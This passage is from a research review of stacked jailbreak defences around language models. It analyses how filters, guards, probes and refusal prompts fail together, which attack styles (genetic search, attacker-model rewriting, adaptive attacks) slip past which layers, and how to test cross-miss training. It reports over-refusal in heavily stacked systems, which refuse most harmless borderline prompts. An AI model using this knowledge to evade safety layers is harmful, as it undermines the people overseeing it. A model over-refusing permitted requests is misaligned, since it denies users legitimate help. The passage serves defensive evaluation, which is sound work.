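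An experiment to test the method would keep the protected model, the guards' inputs and the bounty rules fixed, retrain one guard on attacks that beat the whole stack, and then attack the stack again. This would be very expensive with human red teamers. At the rate found for the exchange guards, about 0.009 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, the experiment would need roughly five million queries before the retraining and another five million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Automated attackers could supply that many queries, but the result would then apply only to attackers that search in a similar way.

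## Measuring whether the layers of a stack fail together

Small open-weight models make such experiments much easier to run, because researchers can switch each layer on and off and run automated attacks as often as they like. Alotaibi and Ahmed used such models to measure how far seven layers fail together. They did not train the layers on one another's misses, so their results describe a stack built without the method. They also found several ways a measured correlation can be misleading, which any test of the method would have to avoid.

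### Seven layers around one model

| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that contain a stretch of text to which the protected model gives a very low probability |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual surface statistics, without using a model |
| Guard | Classifies prompts and answers, using a model with 8 billion parameters |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the protected model's activations about halfway through the network |
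| Early-layer probe | Reads them nearer the input |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a fixed system prompt that makes the model more inclined to refuse |
| Perturbation layer | Runs the model on four copies of the prompt with random character changes and returns an answer of the majority type, refusal or compliance |

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, as the main protected model because layers that almost never fail produce too few failures to correlate. They then repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The attacks used 100 harmful requests from the public collection JailbreakBench.

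The main attack was a genetic search. It put fluent sentences from a fixed pool of 30 in front of the harmful request, kept the most promising prompts and recombined them over 30 generations. The search accounted for the layer it was attacking, and for layers that block prompts, it returned only prompts that the layer let through. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each layer and three times with no layer, for 300 attempts in each case.

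### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements, each of which answers a different question about a stack.

Two layers overlap by behaviour if attacks on them succeed for the same harmful behaviours. The attacker works on one layer at a time and may use a different prompt for each.

Overlap by prompt requires every layer to face the same prompt. This is the quantity in the formula for the joint miss rate.

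Success against the assembled stack measures how well an attacker does when optimising against all the layers at once. Developers need this figure most, and neither kind of overlap determines it.

Even if an attacker can get every behaviour past each of two layers separately, using prompts that the other layer would block, the success rate against both together could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. It depends on how often the attacker can find a single prompt that beats both. The joint attack on the DVERGE image classifiers often found images that beat the classifiers together.

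### A control with no safeguards

With no layer in place, the genetic attack succeeded on 74% of attempts. Because the search is partly random, two runs don't succeed on exactly the same behaviours. Three runs gave pairwise $\varphi$ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. This correlation can't come from a weakness that two layers share, because there were no layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed use it as a control that the correlation between any two layers has to exceed.

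Among the 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard, $\varphi$ for overlap by behaviour ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. No pair was distinguishable from the control, two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, although the values would suggest strong overlap without that comparison. Five pairs exceeded the control, by at most 0.026, but the control's own three values spanned 0.094, and the 95% interval for a single pair was typically 0.343 wide.

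The grader contributed little to the uncertainty. Alotaibi and Ahmed split its repeated judgments of the same answers into two halves, which agreed at a $\varphi$ of 0.926. When they replaced the grader's labels with a human reader's wherever those were available, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

Most of the remaining correlation arose because some requests are easier to get past Vicuna than others. This correlates the results for any two layers, much as Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs make independently written programs fail together. Comparing behaviours that were about equally easy on the unprotected model reduced the average $\varphi$ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the association. The estimate from a second statistical model was 83%. The share was lower in other tests, at 34% on Llama-2 and 48% with a different attack on Vicuna.

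However, this result was almost inevitable for four of the layers, the two filters and the two probes. They blocked none of the final prompts in the genetic attacks on them, so attacking one of these layers was nearly the same as attacking the unprotected model. Six of the 15 pairs combine two of these layers, and comparing those pairs with the control is close to comparing the control with itself. The result is good evidence that uncorrected correlations can mislead, but it is little evidence about whether effective layers have the same blind spots.

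The guard's $\varphi$ with the other layers was only 0.014 to 0.110, but a low $\varphi$ can result from unequal failure rates rather than diversity. The guard let through 3% of attempts and the likelihood filter 72%, and Yang's formula gives a maximum $\varphi$ of about 0.11 for such unequal rates. The measured value for this pair was 0.110, so nearly every behaviour that got past the guard also got past the filter. Their low correlation therefore reflects the guard's strength and not any complementary strength in the filter.

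The comparison also depended on how many times the attack was repeated. On Llama-2, the first two runs without safeguards gave a $\varphi$ of 0.504, and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run added two more values, 0.237 and 0.171, and eight pairs exceeded the average of the three. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, so a few different outcomes could change $\varphi$ substantially.

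### The same prompt in front of every layer

To measure overlap by prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final 100 prompts from each of the eight searches in one repeat. They tried all 800 on every layer and on the unprotected model.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked no prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answer every time. Because the test recorded whether a harmful answer came out, the two layers had identical results and a $\varphi$ of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. Both also had a $\varphi$ of 1 with the unprotected model, which revealed that neither layer had changed any outcome.

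A layer can block many prompts and still add almost no protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, so its correlation was 0.520. Cross-miss training should therefore reward a layer for stopping attacks that the model would have answered.

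The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests to Vicuna as written, but none of the 300 versions optimised as attacks. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark, although Alotaibi and Ahmed had chosen that threshold to block 1% of an unrelated collection of ordinary instructions.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked six combinations of layers as complete stacks. For comparison, they calculated how often the earlier, separate attacks on each layer in a combination had all succeeded on the same behaviour. A developer who tested only individual layers might use this figure to predict the stack's performance.

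| Stack on Vicuna | Success against the stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Success against its best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six layers, without the guard | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation layer | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

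Without the guard, the attack succeeded against the six-layer stack on 0.573 of behaviours, compared with 0.473 predicted from the separate attacks. The four pairs also did worse than predicted, and none was better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack improved on its best layer by 0.074, less than half the predicted improvement. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded against the same six layers on 0.063 of behaviours, compared with a predicted 0.013.

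Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the layers. For the pairs, however, bad luck in the separate searches seems sufficient. If two runs without safeguards each succeed 74% of the time and correlate at 0.62, both succeed on

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

of behaviours. The method would therefore predict 0.67 for a stack of two layers that do nothing, although an attack on that stack would succeed 0.74 of the time. This error of 0.07 is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs. The six-layer prediction requires six separate searches to succeed on the same behaviour, so luck probably affects it even more. The gap is a strong reason to attack the whole stack, but a weaker one to think that its layers undermine each other.

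Interactions between layers are much clearer on harmless requests, because testing them doesn't involve a search that can fail by luck. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layers separately on 100 harmless prompts, and 60 of the prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more that no layer had refused alone, while unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of the 100. Two of the layers change the model's input, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The full stack had an attack success rate of only 0.02, but it also refused 398 of 400 borderline but harmless prompts, which makes it unusable.

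### A second attack reverses the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Vicuna with a second kind of attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites the prompt. It tried a median of only 24 candidates per behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so it was usually less successful. The guard was the exception:

| Layer on Vicuna | Success of the genetic attack | Success of the rewriting attack |
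|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Perturbation layer | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The guard recognised the genetic attack's stock sentences as signs of a jailbreak, but often missed requests that the attacker model had reworded to sound harmless. Of the attempts that got past the guard, 55 succeeded only with rewriting, 6 only with the genetic attack and 3 with both.

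Rewriting attempts failed 81% of the time against the guard, which Alotaibi and Ahmed argue shows it is still useful, but they also failed 78% of the time against the model without any layer. Compared with that model, the guard removed about 96% of the genetic attack's successes and only 13% of the rewriting attack's. This comparison could understate the guard's effect if the searches against it started with an advantage. The genetic attack's searches against each layer did, because they began from prompts found without safeguards.

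The refusal prompt, by contrast, was useless against the genetic attack but cut the rewriting attack's success by two-thirds. A developer who had tested only the genetic attack would have kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt, which would have allowed displacement to the rewriting attack. A stack of these two layers would have one strong layer against each attack, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test that pair by itself. The refusal prompt alone also raised false refusals to 39%.

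### Fixed rules, language models and other combinations

Yang tested 174 text-matching rules and several language-model judges on a fixed set of 1,119 agent actions, so luck in a search could not affect the measured overlap. To compare stacks, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate $J$ if each had the stack's typical miss rate $g$, the geometric mean of its layers' rates:

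$$n = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g}.$$

The two judges each missed 10.5% of actions, and 5.2% of actions got past both. Their score is about 1.3, meaning they protect as well as 1.3 independent layers with the same miss rate. The score would be 1 for two identical judges and 2 for two independent ones. If the miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is above 1.

When referring an action to a human counted as a miss, pairs of judges scored 1.22 to 1.44, and all four judges together scored only 1.65. The rules combined with one judge scored 1.86 to 2.09. Adding a judge from another company didn't help much, since its pairs with the four original judges scored 1.26 to 1.34. These results support combining different kinds of mechanisms, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, more than they support combining models from different companies.

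Yang also took each possible set of three judges and counted the actions that all three missed but an additional layer caught. Across the four sets, the rules caught 86 such actions and a fourth judge caught 22. But the rules missed 52.9% of a separate collection of actions, mostly in cloud systems they had not been written for. Even if it fails independently, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what another layer misses. Yang's data showed no significant correlation between the failures of the rules and the judges, but were too limited to establish that they fail independently.

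One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. This scoring choice changed five of Yang's conclusions. A study of stacks has to fix its scoring rules before comparing correlations, because a change in scoring can look like a drop in correlation.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested many more combinations. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and selected five attacks that worked well on unprotected models. They then ran these with fixed budgets of 5 to 80 queries per harmful goal against combinations of input guards, changes to the prompt and output guards. Their figures for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 permit a rough test of whether miss rates multiply:

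| Guards | Attack success remaining with each guard alone | Remaining if the rates multiplied | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, on inputs | 46%, 20% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on outputs | 33%, 29% | 10% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on outputs | 33%, 29%, 33% | 3% | 13% |

These are averages over attacks and models, so multiplying them gives only an approximate result. GuardReasoner, the third output guard, cut attack success by 67% on its own, but it cut what remained after the other two output guards by only about 18%. Those two had evidently already stopped most of the attacks it could stop.

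The strongest combination that Luo and Han recommend has two input guards, a reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly, and three output guards. It cut attack success by 97.4% on the two older models. With GPT-5.4-mini and a different set of harmful goals, it stopped all the attacks, but the system refused 7.6% of harmless prompts chosen to look risky. A lighter pair of input guards cut attack success by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences, because they chose the attacks using undefended models.

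How often the layers fail together probably depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues report in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. By contrast, *STACK* (2026) reports a 71% success rate for an attack designed to beat a pipeline of input and output classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

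### An experiment that would test the method

No published study appears to have measured the correlation between layers before and after training one on another's misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed used their layers as they were, and of the trained layers, only the two probes shared training data. Yang's rule pack comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but its developer wrote it against separate collections of actions, not the judges' misses.

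A decisive experiment needs more than a comparison of the stack before and after training, because ordinary training can also lower the correlation. Suppose a guard works with several other layers, which together miss 200 of 1,000 test attacks:

| Guard | Misses among those 200 | Misses among the other 800 | Guard's miss rate | Joint miss rate | $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 20% | 10% | 0.38 |
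| After training on ordinary attacks | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5% | 0.25 |
| After training on the other layers' misses | 20 | 80 | 10% | 2% | 0 |

Ordinary training halves the guard's misses everywhere and lowers $\varphi$ without targeting the other layers' weaknesses. The benefit of cross-miss training is the further reduction in the joint miss rate from 5% to 2%, which can be measured only by comparing the two trained guards.

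The experiment could proceed as follows.

1. Researchers choose a protected model and layers that each fail fairly often, so that there are enough misses to compare. They collect attacks of several families and set aside some families and some harmful behaviours for testing.
2. They make three copies of one guard. The first trains on attacks that the other layers missed, whether or not the guard caught them. The second trains on an equal number of ordinary attacks, chosen without regard to the other layers. The third trains on an equal number from the shared pool of attacks that beat the whole stack, and the other layers train on that pool too. All three guards get the same harmless examples.
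3. They assemble the three stacks and set the thresholds so that each refuses the same share of harmless requests. They have to do this on the complete stacks, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers caused many more refusals together than separate tests suggested.
4. They run the same new prompts past every layer and the unprotected model. Half of these prompts come from familiar attack families and half from the held-out ones. This gives the joint miss rate, the conditional miss rate and $\varphi$ for each stack.
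5. They attack the unprotected model and each layer separately, several times each. This provides the control for overlap by behaviour. They also compare behaviours of similar difficulty.
6. They develop a fresh attack against each assembled stack, with the same budget each time and at least two methods of attack. They also run the successful prompts against a saved copy of the original stack.

Separating the effect of the training data from chance would require several training runs of each guard. Each guard should also get the same share of easy attacks, because Ming and colleagues found that training only on hard examples made their guard worse. The shared-pool stack also needs a test of the retrained guard with the original versions of the other layers. Otherwise, an improvement in those layers could look like an improvement in the guard.

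If the first guard has a lower conditional miss rate than the second on both familiar and held-out attacks, and fresh attacks succeed less often against its stack, cross-miss training works better than ordinary training. If the first guard does better only on familiar attack families, and fresh attacks succeed equally often against both stacks, attackers have moved to gaps that the training didn't close. Testing those attacks on the saved stack shows whether the gaps already existed or whether training or the new thresholds opened them. If the first two guards perform alike throughout, the improvement came from the extra data, and selecting the other layers' misses was unnecessary.

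The shared-pool stack could stop the most attacks even if its layers' failures are the most correlated of the three stacks, so the main comparison should be how often attacks succeed against each assembled stack. When overlap is measured by behaviour, a change in $\varphi$ should count as decorrelation only if it is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs without safeguards.

The experiment would be feasible at small scale. About 680 attempts per stack would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 15% and 10%, if the attempts were independent. That would require more than the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, because repeated attempts at one behaviour tend to have the same result. At 720 candidates per attempt, as in the genetic search, attacking three stacks would take about 1.5 million evaluations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic searches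 against single layers and the unprotected model took 1.73 million. A second method of attack and repeated training runs would multiply the computation needed, but researchers could avoid much of it by first checking on fixed prompts whether the three guards differ at all.
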